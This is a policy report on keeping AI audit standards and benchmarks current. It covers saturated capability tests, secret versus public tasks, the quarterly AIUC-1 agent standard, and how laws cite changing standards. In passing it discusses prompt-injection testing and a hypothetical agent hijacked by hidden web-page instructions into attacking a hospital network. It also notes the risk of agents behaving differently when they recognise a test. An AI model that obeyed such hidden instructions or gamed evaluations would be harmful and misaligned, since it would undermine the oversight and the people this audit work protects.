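If an audit criterion requires extra safeguards for any model that solves most of a set of hacking exercises, and every new model now solves all of them, the test can no longer rank new models. It may still be evidence of danger, depending on what passing it was supposed to prove.

If a test closely resembles a real attack, passing it is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, even if many other models also pass. In one outside test, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulation had no active defences, so the result applies only to weakly defended networks. An auditor could keep using the simulation for years to check any developer's claim that a model can't attack such networks. It may also still be useful for comparing smaller models.

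Many tests for dangerous capabilities are much easier than the activity they represent. Developers use them to rule out a capability, reasoning that a model that fails the easy tasks can't do the hard one. Passing is weak evidence that a model can do the hard task, and once every model passes, the test can no longer rule out the capability for any of them.

In its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that its tests of whether models could automate AI research no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the danger threshold. It kept the scores only for comparison with earlier models. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day didn't think it could replace them. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model,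 and conceded that the basis was hard to show to others.

The evidence used in place of a saturated test can be weak, as an earlier case shows. Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated when it judged Claude Opus 4.6, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest risk the staff could choose was "<50% chance". Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on its own tests and the model's months in public use, and called the report's evidence inadequate. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

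Retiring a danger test at this point would benefit the developer, because the test would stop triggering safeguards just as models began to pass it. The publisher should keep the old test in force until a harder one is ready. Until then, an auditor should report that the test can't rule out the danger, and the safeguards should apply unless the developer produces better evidence. Developers can fairly object that very easy tasks would impose expensive safeguards long before a model was dangerous. Publishers can reduce that cost by starting work on the harder test early, for example when the best model first passes half the tasks.

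### Should the tasks be public?

Outsiders found the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read 731 of its tasks. The test also has 276 tasks from private companies' code and 858 held-out tasks, according to devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*. The public can't check whether these other tasks are any better. Private tests also make it hard to hold developers to their own rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often rely on such tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

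Faults in a published test may go unfixed. A commenter on a post about SWE-bench Pro audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and told the maintainers, who didn't reply.

The main argument for keeping tests secret is that published tasks can end up in models' training data. In biology, the tasks may also be dangerous to publish, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) advises designers to minimise such information hazards. But developers can still train models on tasks similar to the secret ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. However, only four of their 60 tests were private, so the study is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

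Publishers can combine the two in several ways. The easiest is to put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the test's files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers search for the string, and it can't protect tasks copied from public code, because the original code doesn't contain it.

A held-out set is more useful for detecting contamination. Suppose a publisher randomly divides 500 tasks into 400 public and 100 secret ones, and a model scores 90% on the public tasks and 70% on the secret ones. The standard error of the difference is about five points, so the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance and likely to be due to contamination. A five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The division has to be random because otherwise the secret tasks may be harder.

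The publisher could also rotate the tasks, perhaps replacing a quarter of them every few months and releasing the old ones for outsiders to audit. This requires a steady supply of good new tasks and a way to link scores across versions. Because outsiders would find faults only after auditors had relied on the tasks, independent reviewers should read new tasks in confidence before anyone uses them.

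Publishers can release much of a test's supporting material even when the tasks are secret. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. For tests of dangerous abilities, a publisher could keep the tasks and detailed requirements secret but release the rest. For ordinary coding tests, public tasks with a held-out set seem better because more people can look for mistakes.

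### What a retirement notice should say

San Joaquin and colleagues want a deprecation report to identify the affected version, say whether all or only part of the test is deprecated, and give the reasons, the timetable and any alternative. It should also explain how to interpret past results. Researchers and investigators should still have access to the old test. If someone other than the test's developer deprecates it, the developer should be able to appeal.

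OpenAI's February notice gave clear reasons and detailed evidence. But OpenAI didn't say when the scores had stopped being meaningful, or whether it had rechecked any safety conclusions that relied on them. A notice for auditors needs to do both, and which conclusions need rechecking depends on why the publisher retired the test:

| Reason for retirement | Conclusions to reopen | Conclusions that can stand |
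|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Recent rankings, and claims that a new model is no more capable than the last | Results from when scores were still spread out |
| Contamination | Claims that a model has an ability, if it may have trained on the answers | Results for models trained before the answers were available |
| Marking too strict | Claims that a model lacks an ability | Passes |
| Marking too lenient | Claims that a model has an ability | Failures |
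| Changed use | Claims about how people use models now | Claims limited to the set-up that the auditor tested |
| Lost link to the risk | Any claim about risk based on the score | The score itself, as a record of what the model did |

The table applies when the publisher found only one kind of fault. SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and overly strict marking, so both its passes and its failures should be rechecked.

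For dangerous abilities, auditors should start with the tests that were marked too strictly. Strict marking makes a model look less capable than it is, so a developer may have released it without safeguards it needed. Marking any saved answers again would show whether the model crosses the threshold after all. Contaminated tests are less urgent because they usually make a model look more capable than it is, and the likely result is unnecessary safeguards.

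The notice also has to reach people who rely on the test. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest publishing it wherever the test first appeared and writing directly to important users. Epoch AI marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" at the top of the benchmark's page and keeps the results and a log of changes below, so a reader who follows a link from an old audit report will see the warning before the score.

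## AI audit standards that are revised on a schedule

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, changes every quarter. Changing a standard like this is harder than adding a warning to a benchmark page, which Epoch AI could do without asking anyone, because a new requirement may mean new work for every company that holds a certificate.

Its publisher is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC wanted to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. A company that sells a customer-service agent, for example, can show the certificate to buyers who worry that the agent will leak their data or hand out refunds.

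### How the standard works

The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC reprinted it in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Under each requirement, the standard lists controls a company should have and others it may have. Requirement D003, for instance, is to stop an agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways. The company should check each action against a list of approved functions, cap transactions and keep logs. It may also require a person to approve sensitive actions.

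AIUC can therefore revise a control and leave the requirement alone, much as the AICPA does with its points of focus.

AIUC writes the text and has the final say on changes. It developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It also has a consortium of corporate security chiefs, who are well placed to propose and comment on changes. Schellman, the first accounting firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor, put the consortium at more than 60 people from Fortune 500 companies. The accounting firm KPMG counts more than 250, but from the Fortune 1000, so some of the growth may come from the wider pool. A large consortium can tell AIUC what buyers worry about, but it is an advisory group chosen from one side of the market, and its size does not oblige AIUC to follow its advice.

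Outsiders can see what has changed, because AIUC publishes a change log and keeps a version history on GitHub. When it merged requirement E007 into E004 in the first quarter of 2026, it left E007 in the list with a note recording the merger. This avoided giving an old identifier a new meaning, as MITRE and OWASP have both done. But the note doesn't record who wanted the merger or whether anybody objected. An ISO committee, by contrast, has to respond to every comment on a draft, including the ones it rejects.

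### Audits every year, tests every quarter

For certification, an auditor accredited by AIUC examines the company's controls, and AIUC tests how the agent behaves. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The auditor returns after a year, but AIUC repeats its tests at least every quarter.

Six of the requirements call for these recurring tests, which cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended subject, other high risks specific to the company, invented facts, and misuse of tools. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, says its certification involved thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's agent went through more than 900 tests, which KPMG said revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities.

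That is a good result, but 900 tests spread over many risks leave a fairly small number for each. Suppose 100 of them were attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and the agent resisted all 100. An agent that follows the hidden instructions in 3% of such attempts would pass all 100 tests about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Resisting all 100 therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 2%, which matters if attackers can try thousands of times.

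An agent can also change a great deal in three months. In its submission, AIUC says a bank should reassess an agent after changes such as a new model version, new instructions, new tools or a longer memory. Under AIUC-1, the company must document which changes need formal review (E004) and test those changes before release (C002). Between AIUC's visits, buyers therefore depend on the company's own judgement about which changes are important.

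The annual audit also limits how quickly a revision takes effect. If researchers publish a new attack in the week after a release, AIUC can add a control against it in the next release, three months later. A company whose audit finished just before that release won't have its controls audited again for a year, so almost 15 months could pass between the publication of the attack and an audit of the control. AIUC can shorten this delay considerably by adding the attack to its quarterly tests straight away. Those tests would show whether the attack works on the agent, but not whether the company has put the new control in place.

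### What changed in 2026

The first three releases of 2026 each brought in material on a different kind of product:

| Release | Main changes | Products concerned |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Changed 26 requirements, merged two into others, labelled the kinds of evidence, and added a questionnaire on scope and controls for voice | Voice agents |
| Second quarter | Strengthened the rules on agents' permissions, outside suppliers and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools | Agents that use outside tools |
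| July | Added requirements on passwords and on generated code | Coding agents |

The details of the first two releases come mainly from a wiki page, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, and those of the voice controls come from Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The first release changed more than half of the standard, but much of this was tidying. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says the January revision clarified existing requirements. Labelling evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party helps auditors know what to request without adding to what the company must do.

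LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 items in the January version, two fewer than in July. The two additions are almost certainly A008 and B010, which are the last in their series and closely suit coding agents. Under A008, companies should prevent leaks of passwords and other secrets, for example by scanning generated code for them before saving it. B010 covers flaws in the code itself. Its controls include writing database queries in a form that prevents SQL injection, the flaw in the search box described earlier, and checking that a software package exists before telling a user to install it. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of them.

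New products seem to be the main reason for these changes, since each release follows a kind of agent that companies were starting to sell or buy. AIUC's customers probably influenced the changes too. Cursor and Lovable, which both make AI coding tools, have AIUC-1 certificates, so the July additions apply directly to companies that AIUC certifies. If Fieldguide's description is right, incidents seem to have influenced the tests more than the standard. This would be sensible, because AIUC can turn last month's attack into a test scenario without rewriting the standard. These reasons are inferred from what changed, which wouldn't be necessary if AIUC gave a reason for each change in its log.

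### Is the text up to date?

Quarterly releases show that somebody has a chance to revise the document four times a year, but not that anybody has checked each requirement against the latest evidence.

In the July text, requirement B001 has companies list the attacks they face and suggests NIST's 2023 classification of attacks on AI as a starting point. NIST published a new edition in March 2025, 16 months before the July release. AIUC evidently knew about it, because it lists the 2025 edition among the sources for the same submission. Three releases in 2026 left the old reference unchanged, though it is only a suggestion and a good auditor will look for the newer edition.

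Whole topics can be missing too. The Cloud Security Alliance compared the second-quarter version of AIUC-1 with its own AI Controls Matrix and found that AIUC-1 lacked seven AI-specific controls, including testing a company's response to an AI incident. AIUC-1 does require plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly invented facts, but the plans only have to be documented, and a documented plan may fail the first time staff try to use it. The Alliance has an interest in finding gaps that its own framework fills, although it also helped to develop AIUC-1. Some of its other examples are more debatable. It says that AIUC-1 has no positive control against prompt injection, but the July text calls for companies to test for such attacks, detect them and filter inputs.

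A more serious omission is that none of the 51 requirements covers whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, although the value of AIUC's quarterly tests depends on this. AIUC acknowledged part of this problem when it told the Financial Stability Board that a model's written reasoning can give false assurance, and recommended relying on records of what the agent did. Companies must already keep such records under requirement E015, so AIUC could have auditors compare an agent's behaviour in the tests with its logged behaviour in ordinary use.

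The standard also includes little about the dangers that most concern auditors of frontier models. Two requirements cover misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and a company can meet either by implementing *or documenting* its safeguards. That may be enough for a customer-service agent built on somebody else's model, but it would be far too little for the model's developer.

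AIUC could make the quarterly schedule more informative by giving every requirement two dates, one for its last change and one for its last review against new evidence. A reader of B001 would then know whether someone had recently decided to keep the 2023 reference or had not looked at it. Australia's NHMRC already asks for a last-review date in clinical guidelines.

### Zeltser's criticisms

The most useful critique of the scheme is Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has followed security certifications since before SOC 2, makes three criticisms.

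AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. The company also has a lot of freedom to choose which tools and data to include. It could certify an agent that only answers questions while selling another that moves money. The first-quarter questionnaire helps because it matches requirements to what an agent can do. AIUC also proposed a definition of an agent to the Financial Stability Board in July. Neither step stops a company from submitting its safest product, so the buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent, model version and tools being sold.

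The company being audited picks its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser points out that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged confidence in SOC reports. The number of auditors is growing, and Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November. More choice probably means lower prices, but also more pressure on auditors to be lenient. AIUC-1 is partly protected because AIUC runs the technical tests, so a lenient auditor can't soften their results. The auditor still judges policies, procedures and documents, where leniency is harder to spot.

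AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

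AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes damage. The argument has some force, and credit rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. But it applies only to agents AIUC insures and losses the policy covers. If a certified agent wastes a buyer's time or harms someone who never makes a claim, AIUC pays nothing. Large claims may also take years to arrive, while certification brings in money now.

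In its submission AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in certification, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create false confidence. This is a fair statement of the risk, and it applies to AIUC-1 as well. The conflict matters for revision in particular, because the company that decides whether to add a difficult requirement also loses a customer if the customer can't meet it. (Whether an insurer is a suitable steward for audit guidance is a question for a later section.)

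Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody has tested an agent, although new certifications take several cycles to earn trust. Zeltser also recommends that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The wiki instead treats a certificate as implicitly current to the latest quarterly update. Zeltser's advice is safer, because a company can pass a test in August even if no auditor has checked any of the controls that AIUC added in July.

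### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA, which is responsible for SOC 2, partnered with AIUC. Their offering combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

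The two parts cover different risks. For an agent that can issue refunds, a SOC 2 examination can show whether the company controls who may change the agent's settings. For AIUC-1, the company provides evidence that the agent can use only approved payment tools and that refunds have a limit, and a tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. A company could do well on one part and badly on the other. For example, its staff accounts might be secure, but a customer might still persuade the agent to refund a purchase that never happened.

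They also change at very different speeds. If AIUC keeps to its schedule, it will publish four more releases in 2027, while the AICPA's proposed SOC 2 criteria would become compulsory only at the end of that year. The AICPA's general rules for this kind of examination, which underlie the criteria, also change slowly. The AICPA proposed changes to them in February and March 2026, took comments until 30 June and was still discussing the comments in August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

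Pairing SOC 2, which changes slowly, with AIUC-1, which changes quickly, makes sense because customers can compare the SOC 2 part from year to year while AIUC updates the tests on agents. It also gives AIUC-1 the backing of the AICPA, a professional body with a long record of disciplining its members and consulting on its standards. But unless the AICPA also gains a say in AIUC-1's revisions, that backing doesn't cover AIUC's quarterly decisions, and buyers may well assume that it does. The combined report should state separately which version of each text the auditor used and when the testing took place.

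The overlap will also grow, because AIUC-1 already covers some of the AI risks in the AICPA's draft, such as prompt manipulation. Since the two will be revised at different times, their advice on the same risks will eventually conflict.

### Slower routes with more authority

AIUC can revise its standard quickly partly because it needs no one else's agreement. Three other sources of AI guidance involve more people or carry more weight:

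| Text | When it changes | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Every quarter | Private standard, which matters if customers ask for it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | When a review leads to a new version | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the law |
| NIST "zero drafts" | While NIST collects comments | None until a standards body adopts the text |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | After a review, normally due within five years | Voluntary international standard, with certificates from accredited bodies |

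The European Union published its code of practice in July 2025. The code describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which began to apply to them on 2 August 2025. Under the Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is to encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards. The Act sets no interval, so the AI Office can respond to events, but the event the Act singles out is a new standard, which usually arrives long after the capability that made it necessary. A better trigger for auditors would be evidence that models can do something that was not expected when the code was written.

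Developers who sign the code also have more at stake than AIUC's customers. A company that dislikes a new AIUC-1 requirement can give up its certificate and keep selling, but a developer that leaves the code must still show regulators that it complies with the Act. The Commission therefore has good reason to consult before changing the text, even though consultation takes time.

NIST started its **zero drafts** project to speed up the writing of AI standards. Its staff collect ideas from anyone interested, write a preliminary text and pass it to a standards body, which can change it as it likes. Testing and evaluation is one of the topics. Starting from a good draft shortens the drafting stage but not the later stages, because a text that went to ISO would still need the usual comments and votes.

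NIST also publishes guidance in its own name, such as the classification of attacks that AIUC-1 cites. NIST can revise this guidance without an international vote, but the gap between the 2023 and 2025 editions shows that it doesn't do so every quarter. Zeltser notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offers no direct route to certification. Auditors can use NIST's work to decide what to test, but they need pass criteria from another source.

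ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. It was published in December 2023, so under the usual five-year rule the committee should review it by the end of 2028. AIUC would publish about 12 releases between January 2026 and the end of 2028. A requirement to assess risks doesn't go out of date when a new attack appears, so the slow schedule does less harm than this comparison suggests. However, a company can follow the process carefully and still deploy an agent that gives refunds to anyone who asks.

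ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and certify them. The AI Governance Handbook dates it to 2025, so its review would normally fall due in 2030. If the committee changes ISO/IEC 42001 in 2028, it will need to check immediately whether ISO/IEC 42006 still fits. AIUC avoids this coordination problem because it both sets the requirements for companies and accredits the auditors. But in the ISO system, an accreditation body that doesn't sell certificates oversees each certifier, and AIUC-1 has no equivalent.

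## Which version binds an audit

When a publisher revises a standard every quarter, a developer, its auditor and a court may each rely on a different version. Which version binds the audit depends largely on how the contract or law cites the standard.

A dated reference names one edition, as in "ISO/IEC 42001:2023". Only that edition applies, even after ISO publishes a newer one. An undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001", means the latest edition with its amendments. ISO's drafting rules call for a date whenever a standard cites a particular clause or table, because the numbering may change. AIUC-1's suggestion to use NIST's 2023 classification of attacks works like a dated reference, so it still referred to the 2023 edition after NIST published the 2025 one.

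Lawmakers can make an outside text binding by citing it instead of reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. In static incorporation, the law adopts one edition, and later revisions have no legal force until lawmakers or an agency adopt them. In dynamic incorporation, each new edition becomes binding automatically.

US federal agencies have to use static incorporation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), incorporation "is limited to the edition of the publication that is approved". The PCAOB did the same when it adopted the AICPA's standards as they stood on 16 April 2003.

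A Californian law on AI auditors, signed in September 2026, lets accountants satisfy several of its requirements by following their profession's rules, including "the attestation standards promulgated by the AICPA", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The clause has no date and looks dynamic, and the AICPA is already revising those standards. If the clause is dynamic, an accountant who audits an AI system in 2029 will need to follow the revised standards, although California's legislators never voted on them. But American courts have sometimes read undated clauses as static, to avoid finding that a legislature gave away its power. Adding a date, or the words "as amended from time to time", would remove most of the doubt.

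### Should a law follow a changing private text?

The case against dynamic incorporation has four premises:

1. People need notice of what the law requires before the state punishes them for breaking it.
2. Legislators must not hand lawmaking over to private bodies.
3. Everyone must be able to read the laws that bind them.
4. A private publisher can change its text without official notice or approval, and can charge for copies.

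Critics conclude that a law should never bind people to whatever a private publisher issues next.

US federal practice meets the demand for notice. An agency that incorporates a text must give its title, date and edition and state that it is a requirement, according to the eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations. Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022) explains that the agency must publish a notice to change the text. But old editions stay in force when nobody updates the rule. American workplace safety rules still cite some industrial standards from the 1960s, and a static reference to a standard revised quarterly would be four editions behind after a year. A dynamic law could also give notice, for example by delaying each new edition for 90 days and having an agency announce the date. The need for notice is therefore a reason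 to draft dynamic clauses carefully, but not to ban them.

The objection about lawmaking is harder to answer. In the federal system, the reply is that an agency approves every edition, so the private body only proposes. The European Union does something similar with harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Legislation sets the essential requirements, and a standard has legal effect only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, though a manufacturer can usually prove compliance in another way. Approval at least requires a decision from somebody accountable to voters, though critics can fairly answer that officials who lack the expertise to judge a technical text will approve whatever they receive.

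Both replies defend systems in which officials approve each edition, so neither justifies full dynamic incorporation. A defender could say that a legislature may leave technical methods to specialists as long as it decides how much risk is acceptable. With AI tests, however, the choice of method is hard to separate from the decision about risk. If a law required extra safeguards above a certain score on a hacking test and cited the test without a date, the publisher could in effect change the law by writing harder questions, because some models, like model C in the earlier example, might then score too low to need the safeguards.

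In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them (case C-588/21 P). Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four of these standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. The Court of Justice overturned a 2021 lower court ruling that had upheld the refusal.

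The judgment concerned documents the Commission held. The court didn't decide whether standards can be copyrighted, or order publishers to put them all online for free. In the United States, agencies must explain where people can examine and readily obtain an incorporated text, though people may still have to buy it. Public.Resource.Org won a related case there in 2023, when a federal appeals court held that its non-commercial posting of incorporated standards was fair use.

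Access is a problem for both static and dynamic references, and publishing the text solves it. AI tests are an exception because publishing the tasks can ruin the test. A legislature that makes a secret test binding should at least require the publisher to disclose what the test measures, how answers are scored and what counts as a pass, and to let an independent reviewer see the tasks.

### Transition periods: PCI DSS 4.0

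Even when everyone agrees which edition is the latest, companies may not have to follow it yet. PCI DSS is the security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses handling card payments. Its publisher, the PCI Security Standards Council, introduced version 4.0 in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | The council published version 4.0, and version 3.2.1 remained valid |
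| 31 March 2024 | The council retired version 3.2.1 |
| June 2024 | The council published version 4.0.1, which clarified the text without adding requirements |
| 31 December 2024 | The council retired version 4.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | The last new requirements became compulsory |

Version 4.0 had 64 new requirements. Thirteen applied immediately to any company assessed against the new version, and the other 51 were only "best practice" until the end of March 2025. The council gave companies two years to move to the new text and three years to meet most of the new requirements.

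To know what an assessor checked, a reader needs both the version number and the date of the assessment. A company assessed against version 4.0.1 in February 2025 could ignore the 51 delayed requirements, while one assessed against the same version in April had to meet those that applied to it.

Some of the delayed requirements covered code that runs on payment pages. Criminals had been planting code on these pages to steal card numbers since at least 2018, when they attacked British Airways, but the requirements became compulsory only in 2025. Companies did need time to prepare, since a large shop may load code from dozens of suppliers. But in January 2025, two months before the deadline, the council dropped these requirements from the short questionnaire used by many small online shops, and instead asked the shops to confirm that their sites were not susceptible to such attacks. Shops that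 had prepared early may have spent money on controls that were no longer required.

A three-year transition would be too long for most AI tests, because the model a developer was preparing to test might no longer be on sale by the end. The length of the transition should depend on how much work the change requires. A developer can often run a new test within days but may need months to redesign how its agents get permission to act. A publisher could require the test result immediately and allow longer for repairs, so that buyers would know about any weakness in the meantime.

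### What the states have enacted

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* names California, Illinois and Virginia, where the non-profit gave lawmakers advice. Their laws differ a great deal:

| Law | What it does | Which standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
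| California SB 813 | Has a state agency designate expert AI auditors, under criteria due by 2028 | The agency sets criteria for auditors, who propose their own tests |
| California AB 1405 | Requires auditors to register from 2029 if they check compliance with state law | "Widely recognized industry standards", where suitable ones exist |
| Virginia's 2026 act | Orders a feasibility study | None |

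Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to have an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's original frontier AI law also required an annual audit, but legislators removed the requirement, and California's main frontier law never had one, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The Illinois law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It doesn't name a standard. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules help with independence and evidence but don't explain how to test a model for dangerous abilities. "Best practices" may not help much either, since CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI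 Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable AI evaluations as notoriously difficult to construct and finds little agreement on the key risks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

Much of what an Illinois auditor checks will come from the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and what would trigger an update. Developers must review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. An auditor therefore needs to record the versions of both the framework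 and any outside standard. A developer can also decide how strictly a standard binds it by citing one edition or promising to follow the latest.

California's SB 813 leaves more to an agency, but less than an earlier version did. That version would have had a state body develop standards for assessing AI systems, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency develops criteria for choosing auditors, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Two designated auditors could therefore give the same model different tests. The agency must publish its criteria online and regularly review them to reflect new technology and best practices, and it can update them without a new law. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these auditors.

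AB 1405 requires registered auditors to list the standards they apply. Auditors have 90 days to correct information on the register after a material change, so the register may show an old edition of a standard for three months. The duty to use industry standards applies only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so it requires nothing for a new danger that no standard yet covers.

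Virginia is the weakest entry on the list. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) direct a commission to study whether a framework for independent verification is feasible. The commission, whose report is due on 1 November 2026, could recommend against such a framework.

### An audit in May, a new test in July, a failure in September

Suppose an auditor examines a frontier developer in Illinois in May 2028, using version 3.1 of a private standard, and the developer passes. On 15 July the publisher releases version 3.2, which adds a mandatory test of whether instructions hidden in a web page can make an agent attack other computers. The developer doesn't run the test. In September its agent reads such a page and attacks a hospital's network, taking it down for two days.

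The auditor can conclude that the model and controls examined in May met version 3.1. The September failure doesn't make that conclusion false, unless the auditor missed something that version 3.1 already covered. The report can't show whether the model would have passed the July test, or whether the developer changed the model over the summer. If a draft of the new test was already public in May, a careful auditor would have mentioned it under the audit's limitations.

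The certificate's meaning in September depends on the scheme's rules. If it certifies conformity with version 3.1 for a year, it is still accurate. If the scheme requires certified companies to meet the current version, the certificate might also remain valid during a transition period, say until January 2029. With no transition period, the developer has been out of compliance since July, and the publisher should have suspended the certificate or at least marked it as not covering the new test. AIUC-1 has a similar gap because it combines annual certificates with quarterly releases. In each of these cases, a valid certificate does not show that the agent could resist hidden instructions.

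A court would first have to decide whether the July test was legally binding, and the answer depends on how the law cites the standard:

| Wording of the law | Was the new test binding in September? |
|---|---|
| "Version 3.1" | No |
| "The standard, as amended from time to time" | Yes, unless a transition period was still running |
| "Best practices" | Uncertain, and experts would probably disagree |
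| "The version adopted by the agency" | Only if the agency had adopted version 3.2 |

The actual Illinois law uses the third kind of wording, but applies it to how the auditor works. A test published in July was probably not best practice in May, so the audit would still count as that year's audit.

If the developer's own framework promised to run every mandatory test in the latest version of the standard, the state's attorney general could argue that the developer broke that promise between July and September. This argument would fail if the framework cited version 3.1. Failing to comply with one's own framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so developers have a reason to prefer dated references, and anyone reading a framework should check for them.

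The hospital can't sue under the Illinois law, which creates no private right of action, but it could sue for negligence. The court would then decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and neither version of the standard would settle that. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. The May audit would help the developer, but the July release would help the hospital because it shows that the danger was known and that a test existed. The hospital's case would be stronger if the test takes only a day to run, since the developer had two months to run it.

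The hospital would also have to show that running the test would have made a difference. If the developer kept the model version on sale in July, an expert could run the test on it now. A failure would suggest that the developer could have found the weakness in time, while a pass would badly damage the hospital's argument about the missed test.

California's SB 813 takes a similar approach to evidence. An audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and failure to comply with a standard doesn't create liability by itself. An early version of the bill went further and presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury occurred. Under that version, a private publisher's choice of deadline would have determined whether the developer had the benefit of this presumption in the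 September case. If the transition period had lasted until January, the certificate would still have been valid and the hospital would have had to disprove reasonable care. Without a transition period, the certificate could have lapsed in July, and the developer would have lost the presumption.

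## Who should maintain AI audit knowledge

Developers, auditors and people harmed by AI all have an interest in who writes the audit tests and sets the deadlines for them.

The body responsible for a shared text is its steward. AIUC does almost everything for AIUC-1 itself, but the work can be divided into at least six jobs, and other fields have given them to different organisations:

| Job | What it involves | Who does it elsewhere |
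|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Receiving reports of new attacks, faulty tests and incidents | More than 400 numbering authorities, for software flaws |
| Drafting | Turning the evidence into a proposed test or criterion | NIST staff, for "zero drafts" |
| Deciding | Adopting, changing or rejecting the draft | The PCAOB's board, subject to the SEC's approval |
| Publishing | Issuing numbered versions and keeping the old ones | MITRE, for ATT&CK |
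| Hearing appeals | Reviewing a decision when somebody objects | ISO's technical management board, for its committees' decisions |
| Paying | Funding the other five jobs every year | CISA, for CVE |

Developers can safely do some of these jobs, such as drafting tests. If a developer's draft happens to suit its own models, a panel can reject it, but the test will be adopted if the developer also has the deciding vote.

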